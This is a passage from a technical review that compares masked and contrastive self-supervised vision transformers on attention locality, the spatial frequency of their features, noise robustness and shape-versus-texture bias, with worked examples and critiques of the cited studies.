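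Under the masked loss, the model has to predict the content of each hidden patch. Consider a hidden patch in a small local area. With uniform attention, its prediction is an average of all visible patches. That average consists mostly of the global area's feature, which is wrong for this patch. Gradient descent first reduces this error by lowering the attention score between the patch's position and the global feature to about $-\log P$, while all other scores stay near zero. Once the global area no longer dominates, the score for the patch's own area starts to grow. The more attention that area gets, the larger the gradient that increases its score. By the end of training, the hidden patch gives nearly all its attention to the visible patches of its own area.

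Whether the first phase happens depends on what Huang and colleagues call the information gap:

$$\Delta = (1-\kappa_s) - 2(1-\kappa_c)$$

At the start, the global area's share of attention is on the order of $P^{-(1-\kappa_c)}$, and the share of the patch's own area is on the order of $P^{-(1-\kappa_s)}$. The gradient that moves attention off the global area grows with the square of the first share, while the gradient that moves it towards the patch's own area grows with the second share. The first gradient is larger if $2(1-\kappa_c)$ is smaller than $1-\kappa_s$, that is, if $\Delta$ is positive. In the example above, $\Delta = 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$, so there are two phases. If $\Delta$ is negative, or if the hidden patch is in the global area, the score for the patch's own area grows from the start. The final attention pattern is the same in all cases.

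The contrastive version averages all patch outputs into one vector per view and compares the vectors of two views with different patches hidden. If $a_i$ is the share of attention on area $i$ in one view and $b_i$ the share in the other, the similarity of the two views is essentially $\sum_i a_i b_i$. If both views split attention 70/30 between two areas, the similarity is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If both put all their attention on the same area, it is 1. Training therefore favours concentrating attention on a single area, and because the sum does not depend on the query's location, it gives patches no incentive to attend to their own area. The global area starts with the most attention and so receives the largest gradient. The result is attention collapse, in which every patch attends to the global area even when the information gap is negative.

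### How far the proof applies

Huang and colleagues prove that attention depends on the query under the masked loss but not under the contrastive loss. Their proof doesn't involve distance. An area does not have to be contiguous, and in the masked model, a patch in the global area attends to visible patches throughout that area, however far apart they are. Short attention distances follow only if we also assume that patches with similar content tend to lie close together, which is true of most photographs.

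The comparison between the losses is also not quite even, because the contrastive model, for technical convenience, forms its queries from positions only and its keys from content only. It has no term that links two positions, so it could not learn to attend to the neighbouring patch under any loss. Real contrastive models have no such restriction, as the unusual heads in MoCo's third layer show. A one-layer model also cannot account for depth, and in real models collapse occurs mainly in the later layers.

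The proof also relies on an average over the patches, whereas MoCo v3 and DINO compute their losses from the class token. Their losses therefore do not directly train the attention of the patch tokens in the last layer, where these tokens use the query weights learned for the class token. Sharing these weights may partly cause the collapse in that layer, through a different mechanism from the one in the proof.

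The simplified model of masked training resembles SimMIM, whose encoder processes both hidden and visible positions. MAE's encoder receives only visible patches. Huang and colleagues analyse the step in which a hidden position attends to visible patches with the right content. In MAE, this step happens in the decoder, which is also where Park and colleagues measured the higher mutual information. The proof therefore does little to explain why MAE's encoder would attend locally.

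### Absolute position in keys and queries

Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, trace local attention to a different source, the positional effect, which is the tendency of a vector to reflect a patch's absolute position regardless of what the image shows. They collected the key vectors of one layer from many images, sorted them into 27 clusters and calculated how much information a patch's location gives about its cluster. In MAE, the bottom-left corner consistently falls into the same cluster across images, whereas it would fall into different clusters if the keys reflected content.

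Some regularity of this kind is natural, since photographs tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom. Yu and colleagues therefore computed the same figure for human-made labels of the images. The keys of every model had a higher figure than the labels, and the difference was largest for masked and mixed-objective models. DINO's keys show a positional effect in layers 2 and 3 that then fades, while in MAE's keys it becomes strong around layer 5. In both models the effect is much weaker in the patch tokens than in the keys, so the key weights evidently make positional information more prominent.

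The study measured locality as the unnormalised mutual information between queries and keys. This measure declines with depth in DINO, MoCo v3 and Mugs, another contrastive model. In MAE it rises at mid-depth, about where the positional effect appears in the keys, and stays high to the end. Across all models and layers, the positional effect in keys and queries correlates with this measure at 0.70. Yu and colleagues conclude that the positional effect causes the locality. They argue that because attention weights are normalised dot products of queries and keys, the content of the queries and keys determines the attention pattern.

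This argument is too quick. A query can be split into a part that depends only on position and a part that depends on content, $q_i = a_i + c_i$, and so can a key, $k_j = b_j + d_j$. The dot product then has four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = a_i \cdot b_j + a_i \cdot d_j + c_i \cdot b_j + c_i \cdot d_j$$

A strong positional effect means that $a_i$ and $b_j$ are large. For this effect to make attention local, $a_i \cdot b_j$ must also be largest when $i$ and $j$ are neighbours. Equally large $a_i$ and $b_j$ could instead make every patch attend to the top row. The content term $c_i \cdot d_j$ can also produce local attention without positional information, because neighbouring patches often look alike.

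The correlation also has limits. Mutual information measures whether different queries attend to different keys, not whether those keys are nearby. The data points are layers of the same few networks, so they are not independent. MAE is the only purely masked model in the sample. Yu and colleagues also count iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 as masked models, but all three have an image-level loss as well. Much of the correlation could therefore reflect other differences between these models and the contrastive ones, such as the far larger datasets used to train DINOv2 and DINOv3.

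Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, measured the terms of such a split directly. They defined the positional part of a token as the average over many images at its location, minus the mean over all locations. The content part is the token's deviation from the average at its location. They calculated how much each combination of these parts contributes to the query–key products in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2 with registers. In both models, the combinations that involve content account for most of the total, particularly in the deeper layers, although some heads specialise in purely positional interactions. Yu and colleagues found the strongest and most persistent locality in DINOv2 with registers. If position alone produced that locality, the purely positional term would probably be larger.

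This does not refute the positional account. Attention weights depend only on how a query's scores differ between keys. A large content term that is similar for all keys would therefore hardly affect the attention map, and a small positional term could still determine it. Also, neither model was trained purely by masked image modelling.

One could settle this by removing the positional part of MAE's queries and keys, leaving the content unchanged, and seeing whether attention spreads out. The tools for this exist. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on four ViT-B models that add a position embedding at the input, including a supervised model and DINO. In the supervised model, 20 of 3,840 features formed a coordinate system, and most of them were active in a band of one or two rows or columns. Setting these features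 to zero at the third layer reduced a linear probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while removing 20 random features reduced it only to 99.1%. In all four models, exchanging the positional features between patches without changing the image lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points.

So these networks use the position information they encode. But Mannes and colleagues did not include MAE or SimMIM, and they measured token similarity and model accuracy, not how far attention reaches. In *AdPE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) shifted the position embeddings of hidden patches during masked pretraining in whichever direction made reconstruction hardest, so that the model could not simply rely on the nearest visible patches. Fine-tuned accuracy for ViT-B rose by 0.8 points over MAE, but part of the improvement came from a new cropping scheme they introduced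 at the same time.

### Position or content

The two explanations conflict over the scores that link one position to another. Yu and colleagues attribute local attention to these scores. In the proof by Huang and colleagues, they stay close to zero throughout masked training, and the model learns to link positions to features instead.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why links between positions fail to develop. Such links would draw attention to hidden patches as readily as to visible ones, although hidden patches have no content. They would also be unreliable, because which positions belong together changes from cluster to cluster. Neither reason applies well to MAE's encoder. It contains no hidden patches, and the second reason is weak for natural images in general, since adjacent patches resemble each other in almost any scene. Position-to-position links may well be worth learning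 for MAE's encoder on natural images, even though they are useless in the simplified data.

Evidence from MAE's decoder suggests that a masked model can use both position and content to choose where to attend, starting with position and refining the choice by content. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (2023) shows attention maps in which the hidden patches attend mainly to the visible patches around them in the first decoder layer. In the second layer, attention begins to shift towards patches with related content, and in later layers it goes mostly to those patches.

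The same study hints that much of the benefit of MAE pretraining comes from very general regularities. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 81.8% with pretraining on a single image, 82.9% with pretraining on all of ImageNet, and 78.6% with no pretraining. One image can't teach a network what a thousand classes look like, but it contains plenty of evidence that nearby patches are similar. A network could plausibly learn local attention from that evidence, though the accuracy figures alone don't show that it did.

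### Changing the masking pattern

If attention stays local because the model has to fill in hidden patches, the size and number of those patches should affect how local it is. Xie and colleagues summarise both with the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. For an isolated hidden square, this distance is one sixth of the side length, or about 5 pixels for the 32-pixel squares that SimMIM uses by default. When most of the image is hidden, neighbouring hidden squares merge into larger gaps and the distance grows.

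*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* compared SimMIM models with different masking ratios and patch sizes, and plotted their attention distance against their prediction distance. Attention was most local at moderate prediction distances, between 10 and 20 pixels, where fine-tuned accuracy was also highest. Since the loss and the architecture were the same throughout, this is good evidence that the reconstruction task itself affects how far attention reaches.

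Xie and colleagues had suggested that a short prediction distance would make the network learn too many short connections, so the models with the shortest distances should have had the most local attention. Surprisingly, they did not, possibly because a gap of a few pixels is so easy to fill that the task does little to shape attention of any kind. The exact curve may not apply to ViT-B, because the experiment used Swin-B, which computes attention within small windows and so limits how far any head can reach.

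Studies of MAE describe a steadier trend. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) argues that MAE learns correlations between different parts of an image, and that the masking ratio and patch size set the scale of those correlations. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) reports that a token on an object attends mostly to its surroundings when the model was pretrained with little masking. As the ratio rises, the token attends to more of the object, but attention to the rest of the object weakens again at the most extreme ratios. This second result comes from example maps rather than measured distances, but it makes sense for MAE. At a ratio of 75%, most of a patch's immediate neighbours are missing from the encoder's input, so the encoder has to use more distant ones.

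The claim that masked training keeps attention local therefore applies to particular settings. The best-known comparisons used SimMIM with 32-pixel squares and 60% masking, close to the settings that produced the most local attention in the Swin-B experiment.

### Restricting attention, and fine-tuning

When Park and colleagues confined MoCo's attention to a window around each patch, linear-probing accuracy fell and fine-tuned accuracy rose. The window shortens the reach of attention, but it also makes attention collapse impossible, because patches in opposite corners no longer share any keys. Even a head that ignored content and spread its attention evenly over a 3 by 3 window would have a normalised mutual information of about 0.58. The gain in fine-tuning could therefore come from shorter reach, more varied tokens or both. Park and colleagues favour token variety as the explanation and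 cite a related result by Wei and colleagues (2022), who improved the fine-tuned accuracy of contrastive models by training a new network to reproduce those models' features. This procedure made the range of attention more diverse.

Fine-tuning tests this further because it replaces the masked loss with an image-level one while starting from the same weights. After Park and colleagues fine-tuned SimMIM for ImageNet classification, the normalised mutual information of its late layers fell sharply. MoCo's remained lower in most layers, but the gap had narrowed. This agrees with the uniform late heads of the supervised DeiT and supports the central idea of Huang and colleagues' proof, that a loss on a single summary of the image does little to keep the patches' attention maps distinct. A description of SimMIM's late heads after pretraining may therefore no longer be true once the model has been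 fine-tuned to classify images.

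## Spatial frequency in the features and in the input

Park and colleagues associate contrastive models with low spatial frequencies and masked models with high ones, based on two different measurements. They calculated how rapidly the patch tokens inside the network vary across the token grid. They also added noise of a chosen frequency to the image's pixels and recorded how much accuracy dropped. A high frequency in the token grid is much coarser than one in the pixels, so the two results need separate treatment.

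### The spectrum of the token grid

Each of the 768 entries, or channels, of a patch token has one value per patch and so forms a 14 by 14 map. The Fourier transform rewrites such a map as a sum of waves. In a single row of $N$ tokens with values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the wave that completes $u$ cycles along the row has the amplitude

$$|X_u| = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i\,un/N}\right|$$

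For $u = 0$, this is the absolute value of the sum of all the values. The fastest wave, $u = N/2$, alternates from one token to the next, and its amplitude is the absolute value of $x_0 - x_1 + x_2 - \dots$ The relative log amplitude compares the two:

$$\Delta = \ln|X_{N/2}| - \ln|X_0|$$

The row (3, 1, 3, 1) has a sum of 8 and an alternating sum of 4, so $\Delta = \ln(4/8) \approx -0.69$. The row (2.2, 1.8, 2.2, 1.8) has the same sum but an alternating sum of 0.8, so $\Delta = \ln(0.8/8) \approx -2.30$. The lower score means the tokens vary less from one to the next, relative to their average.

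Park and Kim (2022) used this measure in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* to compare vision transformers with convolutional networks, and Park and colleagues adopted it. On the two-dimensional grid, Park and Kim plot only the amplitudes along half of the diagonal, where the highest-frequency wave is a checkerboard.

The score is easy to misread because it compares a single wave with the mean. The row (1, 1, 1, 5) scores −0.69, the same as (3, 1, 3, 1), although it has one outlier and no alternating pattern. A few attention sinks could therefore be mistaken for fine detail. Adding 2 to every token in (3, 1, 3, 1) gives (5, 3, 5, 3) and lowers the score to $\ln(4/16) \approx -1.39$, even though neighbouring tokens differ by as much as before. Collapsed attention similarly shifts all tokens together, so MoCo's low score may partly be another measure of attention collapse.

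### Frequency by depth

Park and colleagues found much lower high-frequency amplitude in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM. The amplitude falls in the last few layers of MoCo and in the last four layers of SimMIM. Park and colleagues note that it falls in SimMIM's last layers even though those layers attend locally, and suggest that they act as a decoder. Linear-probing accuracy also declines in SimMIM's last layers, which fits this explanation.

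Local attention can still smooth features, because an attention head computes weighted averages, which tend to remove rapid variation. If every token in (3, 1, 3, 1) attends equally to itself and one neighbour, the head outputs (2, 2, 2, 2). A head that attends to a single patch can preserve rapid variation, however far away that patch is. Attention distance alone therefore does not determine the frequencies in the token grid.

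Park and Kim found that attention in a supervised vision transformer almost always lowers the high-frequency amplitude, except in the early layers, while the small networks between the attention steps raise it. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* gives a theoretical account of the smoothing, in which too many attention layers would leave only the constant component of the token maps.

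Measurements of MAE support the idea that SimMIM's last layers act as a decoder. MAE's later encoder layers, except the last, do not reduce the high-frequency amplitude, and its decoder's features have lower frequencies than its encoder's. However, Park and colleagues took these measurements without masking any patches, so the decoder received the whole encoded image and no mask tokens, which never happens during pretraining.

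Fine-tuning for classification narrows the difference between SimMIM and MoCo. SimMIM still has the higher frequencies, but its late layers shift towards lower ones.

### Rising frequencies in supervised models

Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026), in *Spec²R*, found high frequencies in the token grids of supervised models, which is evidence against the idea that an image-level loss leads to low frequencies. They projected every layer's patch tokens onto the three directions in which the final layer's tokens vary most, and computed the average frequency of the resulting maps. They excluded the zero frequency, so a vector shared by all tokens does not affect the result.

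In DINO, the average spatial frequency of the features falls over the first seven layers and then stays level or declines slightly. In three supervised ViT-B/16 models (DeiT-III, a distilled DeiT and FlexiViT), it rises with depth. Attention rarely raises it in any of the models. The increase in the supervised models comes from the MLP blocks, and in DeiT-III it occurs in layers 5 to 8.

The late heads of the original DeiT are about as uniform as MoCo's, so uniform attention and a smooth token grid probably do not always go together. Attention sinks may explain some of the rise in DeiT-III.

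Wróbel and colleagues then tested the effect of reducing the high frequencies. They fine-tuned only the small networks and the classifier for about 1,300 steps, penalizing any increase in frequency from layer to layer and any departure from the original predictions. DeiT-III's ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.4%. In the last layer, the overlap between the class token's best attention head and object outlines rose from 17% to 40%, compared with 31% in DINO.

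Much of the rapid variation was evidently unnecessary for classification. However, the network may have re-encoded some of the information during fine-tuning, and a frequency penalty ten times as strong reduced accuracy to 71.7%. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat a frequency's amplitude in the tokens as a measure of how much the classifier relies on it.

### What a 14 by 14 grid can represent

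A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, one for the peak and one for the trough. A row of 14 tokens can therefore represent at most 7 cycles per image. On a 224-pixel image, the shortest period is 32 pixels, or two patches. Fur, fabric and grass usually vary over much shorter distances.

An image of fine stripes can produce a low-frequency token grid. For example, vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels complete 56 cycles across a 224-pixel-wide image. Each 16-pixel patch contains exactly four cycles, so all the patches are identical. Their tokens are also identical before the network adds position embeddings, and the token grid contains only the zero frequency. If the stripes are slightly wider, so that 55 cycles fit across the image, each patch starts at a slightly different point in the cycle, and the channel values go through one slow cycle from left to right. Conversely, a checkerboard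 of plain black and white squares, each the size of a patch, has no fine texture but produces the highest frequency the grid can hold.

The detail inside a patch can survive in the channels of its token, because the first linear map turns 768 colour values into 768 entries. *AttentionViz* (2023), which presents a tool for visualising attention, fed images of plain waves to a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches and found a head whose queries and keys sort the patches by the wave's frequency along one axis and its angle along the other. So the head has access to the fine pattern inside a patch, and two tokens can represent different patterns without any change in how fast the tokens vary across the grid.

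The first linear map can also filter pixel frequencies, before the image becomes a grid of tokens. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, and found that the fine-tuned map amplifies low pixel frequencies and suppresses high ones. A network can therefore become less sensitive to fine detail through a change that relative log amplitude in later layers does not measure.

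The same distinction affects the explanation of MAE's blurred reconstructions. Low frequencies across the decoder's tokens need not blur the image, because the decoder's last linear map produces all 768 colour values of a patch from one token. A perfectly uniform token grid could still yield 196 copies of a sharply textured tile. The squared-error loss explains the blur more directly than the decoder's preference for low frequencies, which Park and colleagues give as the cause. When the model cannot tell which of several fillings is right, the best prediction is their average, in which fine detail largely cancels out.

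### Noise in chosen frequency bands

To find out which pixel frequencies matter for a model's answers, one has to change the pixels. Park and colleagues used a test that Park and Kim had applied earlier in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021), following work by Shao and colleagues. It starts with random noise $\delta$ of the same size as the image $x_0$, removes all frequencies outside a chosen band, and adds the rest to the image:

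$$x_{\text{noise}} = x_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta)\odot M_f\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and the mask $M_f$ is 1 inside the band and 0 elsewhere. The experimenter moves the band from low to high frequencies and records the drop in accuracy at each position. Each band is $0.1\pi$ wide, on a scale where $1.0\pi$ means alternation from one pixel to the next, or 112 cycles across a 224-pixel image. The token grid's limit of 7 cycles corresponds to about $0.06\pi$, so even the "high" frequencies in the token spectrum fall within the lowest noise band.

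With linear probes on ImageNet, high-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy considerably more than MoCo's. After fine-tuning, the difference remained but was much smaller. These results are better evidence of reliance on high frequencies than the token spectrum is, because they measure the effect on the classifier's predictions.

It is less clear that the training objective causes the difference. Blur is one of the distortions that MoCo v3 is trained to ignore, and blurring removes high frequencies, so the model is directly trained to ignore those too. A contrastive model trained without blur might do worse in the noise test. The linear probes also start from very different accuracies. The fine-tuned models allow a fairer comparison, but the difference between them is smaller.

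Park and colleagues interpret SimMIM's vulnerability to high-frequency noise as a sign that it classifies by texture, but frequency and texture only partly correspond. A sharp outline contains high frequencies, and a zebra's broad stripes in close-up are a low-frequency texture.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP's vision transformers withstand Gaussian pixel noise less well than supervised ones, and traced much of the difference to preprocessing. CLIP rescales pixel values with its own constants, and substituting the constants that the supervised models use made it more robust. Differences in noise robustness between model families can therefore come partly from input scaling, which is unrelated to the loss.

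### What models can extract from high frequencies alone

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) removed frequencies instead of adding noise. The researchers filtered images to keep only frequencies of at least 32 cycles per image. On a 224-pixel image, these waves repeat every 7 pixels or less, well within a 16-pixel patch. They trained a linear probe on 16 filtered images per class and tested it on other filtered images. The table gives the average over 11 datasets, in per cent.

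| Model | Accuracy on filtered images | Share of accuracy on unfiltered images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1 | 65 |
| DINOv2 | 49.5 | 60 |
| SigLIP | 44.7 | 54 |
| CLIP | 36.7 | 49 |

Even CLIP keeps about half of its accuracy when the images contain only frequencies too high for the token grid to represent directly, so its features must carry information about detail finer than a patch.

The two mixed-objective models keep more than the two language-supervised ones. This may be because their masked patch-level loss requires information about individual patches, whereas captions seldom describe fine detail. But the models also differ in training data and much else, so the table cannot separate these causes. The table also measures reliance in a different sense from the noise test. The probe was trained on filtered images and could learn to use whatever remained, while a classifier trained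 on ordinary images might ignore the same information. CLIP, for example, extracts the least from high frequencies, yet with its usual preprocessing it is easily disturbed by pixel noise, which is mostly high-frequency.

Neither this test nor the layer-by-layer analysis by Wróbel and colleagues includes MAE or SimMIM. Few recent tests of frequency reliance appear to compare MAE directly with DINO or CLIP models. The evidence on purely masked models still comes mainly from Park and colleagues' comparison of SimMIM with MoCo.

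### Changing the frequencies in the masked task

*Exploring the Coordination of Frequency and Attention in Masked Image Modeling* (Gui, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses frequency to redesign masked training. It starts from the idea that random masking devotes too much of the training to the background. An earlier version of the method preferentially masked the patches to which the class token attends most. The later version added frequency because attention is sometimes concentrated on the wrong regions.

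The method applies a low-pass filter to the token maps and calculates how large each filtered token is relative to the unfiltered tokens. It multiplies this value by the class token's attention to the patch to get a score that determines how likely the patch is to be hidden. It therefore hides smooth, strongly attended regions most often. An optional step discards patches with middling scores to save computation. With this step, the method hides 45% of the patches, discards 40% and leaves 15% visible, which preserves MAE's ratio of three hidden patches to each visible one.

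For an MAE-trained ViT-S, weighted masking raised linear-probing accuracy on ImageNet from 47.4% to 48.8%, but with the discarding step it was 47.0%. Fine-tuned accuracy was 80.6% with either random or weighted masking, and 80.4% with discarding. In a separate ablation, adding the frequency term to the attention term raised linear-probing accuracy from 27.6% to 28.4% without discarding and from 28.4% to 32.9% with it, while fine-tuned accuracy barely changed. Gui and colleagues thus found a modest benefit in choosing hidden patches partly by frequency, but they computed frequency on the token grid, so their results are weak evidence of which pixel frequencies the trained encoder uses.

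*PixMIM* (2023) instead removes the high frequencies from the image that MAE has to reconstruct, so the network is no longer trained to reproduce fine texture. Its reconstructions are less accurate than MAE's at high frequencies. *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) randomly removes either the low or the high frequencies from the whole image, without hiding any patches, and trains the network to predict the missing frequencies.

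Masked training can therefore require quite different frequencies depending on what is hidden and what the loss measures. However, different reconstructions do not show that the encoders differ, because the decoder could account for the difference. Running the noise test on encoders trained with and without PixMIM's filtered target would test more directly whether the target determines which frequencies a masked model relies on.

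## Shape and texture in classification decisions

Sensitivity to high-frequency noise is only indirect evidence that a model classifies by texture. A more direct test uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Much of the debate over whether vision models favour shape or texture is based on such images.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, devised the standard version of the cue-conflict test for convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, bottle and airplane. They also collected 48 texture images, three per class, showing either a surface, such as elephant skin, or many copies of an object, such as bottles. Using style transfer, which repaints one image in the local patterns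 of another, they then made 1,280 cue-conflict images, including a cat with elephant skin.

In 80 of these images the shape and the texture come from the same class, and researchers leave them out. Suppose a model gives the shape's class $n_s$ times and the texture's class $n_t$ times on the remaining 1,200 images. Then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

For example, if a model assigns 300 images to the shape's class, 500 to the texture's class and 400 to an unrelated class, its shape bias is 300/(300 + 500) = 37.5%. The score excludes the 400 unrelated answers.

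People who saw each image briefly, and were not told to favour shape or texture, had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four CNNs scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50, the usual reference model in later studies, scored 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the architecture does not make this result inevitable. They made a second dataset, Stylized ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicates the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a network that can only combine information within areas of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the right class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of stylised images when it was trained and tested on the stylised version. Training on ordinary ImageNet evidently does little to make a network learn the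 shapes of whole objects.

### MoCo, SimMIM and the supervised transformer

Park and colleagues compared MoCo v3, SimMIM and a supervised vision transformer on Stylized ImageNet, using linear probes. MoCo relied most on shape and SimMIM most on texture, with the supervised model in between. After fine-tuning, MoCo still relied more on shape than SimMIM did, but the difference was much smaller.

This result is harder to interpret than a cue-conflict score. In Stylized ImageNet, the texture comes from a painting rather than from another class, so a wrong answer shows that the change of texture disrupted recognition, but not that the model chose the texture's class over the shape's. A weak probe also makes more mistakes on all images, stylized or not, and SimMIM's linear-probing accuracy on ordinary ImageNet is about 20 points below MoCo's. Park and colleagues plot their results by shape category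 without defining the score, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the weaker probe.

The probe matters because MoCo and SimMIM output vectors rather than class labels after pretraining. The researcher has to add a classifier, so the measured shape bias belongs to the network and the classifier together. This is a particular problem for masked models, which hold much of their information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. If SimMIM's features encoded both outlines and textures, but only the textures were linearly readable, a linear probe would classify by texture and a more flexible classifier might not.

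Fine-tuning avoids this limit but changes the network. Park and colleagues also used strong image distortions, including CutMix, for fine-tuning but not for linear probing. The difference between the two networks was smaller after fine-tuning. The probes may have exaggerated it, or training on labels and distorted images may have made the networks more alike.

### Other results for masked models

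*Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) also reports a lower shape bias for a masked model, MAE, than for a contrastive one, MoCo v3. But the two studies disagree on how masked and supervised training compare. Here the supervised model has the lowest shape bias of all, whereas Park and colleagues found that their supervised model had a higher shape bias than SimMIM, a masked model.

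The same study suggests that MAE scored lower because a model trained to reproduce the original pixels has to learn their texture. A contrastive variant of MAE supports this explanation, since it had about the same shape bias as MoCo v3. The masked models also became more biased towards texture as pretraining went on, perhaps because they learn to complete an object's shape early and spend the rest of training learning its surface. Comparisons between model families can therefore depend on how long the models were pretrained.

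*A Unified View of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that masked training tends to increase shape bias. Its models learned to predict a teacher network's output rather than pixels, and shape bias increased with both CLIP ViT-B/16 and MAE ViT-B/16 as teachers. If both results hold, hiding patches does not in itself make a model favour texture, and the pixel target is the more likely cause.

Some of the disagreement may come from studies using different scores. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* applies ImageNet-trained linear probes to MAE and measures the fraction of cue-conflict images that the model classifies by shape. This shape accuracy can rise because a better probe recognises more images, even if texture answers rise in proportion and the shape bias stays the same.

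Contrastive training does not guarantee a preference for shape either. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, argue that it lets a network take shortcuts that result in texture bias. Two crops of one photograph usually share their textures, so a network can often match them without representing the object's outline. To counter this, they grouped object silhouettes by similarity and trained the network to move each image's vector towards the centre of its silhouette's group. They report that this increased shape bias. After 100 passes through ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it also raised linear-probing accuracy to 70.2%, against 65.8% for the best standard method. After 400 passes, however, the standard methods did better, reaching up to 77.2% against 71.8%. These experiments used ResNet-18, a small CNN, so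 they are only indirect evidence about vision transformers.

### Language-supervised models

CLIP can classify images without an added classifier. Its text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and the model chooses the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP this way on the cue-conflict images and compared it with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The table gives some of the results in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's reported shape bias and total accuracy.

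| Model | Shape bias | Images classified by shape | Images classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 22.3 | 15 | 52 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 20.8 | 15 | 57 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised on ImageNet-21k | 45.4 | 29 | 35 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, CLIP | 59.8 | 50 | 34 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 32.1 | 27 | 56 |

CLIP's ViT-L/14 has the highest shape bias in the table, but comparing it with the supervised ViT-B/16 does not isolate the effect of language supervision, because the CLIP model is also larger and was trained on far more images. With ResNet-50, where the architectures are closely matched, training on 400 million captioned images made almost no difference to shape bias.

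*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports values for two smaller CLIP transformers, 47.1% for ViT-B/16 and 56.4% for ViT-B/32. Its values for ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 are within about a point of the other study's, so it seems reasonable to combine the two sets. On that basis, CLIP's ViT-B/16 is less than two points above the supervised ViT-B/16. Most of CLIP's apparent advantage therefore disappears when model size and patch size are the same, even though CLIP still has the larger dataset.

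Larger patches seem to increase shape bias, since ViT-B/32 scores nine points higher than ViT-B/16 with the same loss and training data. But ViT-L/14, which has the smallest patches of the three, scores 59.2%, so model size probably matters too. The effect of size is not consistent, since EVA-02-CLIP-8B has a lower shape bias than a five-billion-parameter model from the same family (56.6% against 62.5%). None of these comparisons changes only the training objective.

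Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than any of these. It lowered the shape bias of CLIP's ViT-L/14 from 59.8% to 32.1%, while the share of images the model assigned to one of the two correct classes barely changed (83.8% against 82.8%). The fine-tuned model recognised the cues about as well, but it classified images by texture far more often. Much of the shape-bias score of an MAE fine-tuned on ImageNet may likewise come from the fine-tuning.

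Gavrikov and colleagues also studied vision-language models, in which a language model receives the output of an image encoder and answers questions about the picture. When asked to choose among the 16 classes, these models had shape biases between 47.9% (GPT-4V) and 73.8% (a version of InstructBLIP). Their scores ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above those of their own encoders. Rewording the question could shift the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 across a range of 23 points with little effect on accuracy. The encoder's output must therefore contain both shape and texture cues, and the processing after the encoder helps determine which cue the answer is based on.

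The same study is one of the few to compare shape bias directly with frequency preference. Each test image combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another, and the study counted how often the model chose each photograph's class.

| Model | Shape bias (%) | Preference for low frequencies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2 | 52.4 |

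Park and colleagues' account, in which low frequencies carry shape and high frequencies carry texture, would predict the opposite ordering. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can favour both shape and high frequencies.

### Problems with the cue-conflict test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question the cue-conflict test itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The test's images are made by style transfer, which separates shape from texture according to a neural network's internal features, and these need not match what people mean by shape and texture. An image meant to contribute only texture can also bring recognisable contours with it. To check this, they compared how well models recognise each class in cue-conflict images and in pure silhouettes or edge drawings. Recognition of the supposed shape cue was related to recognition of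 the edge drawings but hardly to recognition of the silhouettes, and recognition of the supposed texture cue was also related to recognition of the shape drawings.

The balance between the cues also varies between images. In one image, an elephant's texture covers a keyboard so completely that it is unrecognisable. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in such images, average accuracy was 78% for shape and 42% for texture. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

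This weakens the comparison with humans in particular, because a person who cannot identify the texture will answer by shape regardless of preference. It is less clear that the texture is too weak for the models, since ResNet-50 chooses the texture's class for about half of the images.

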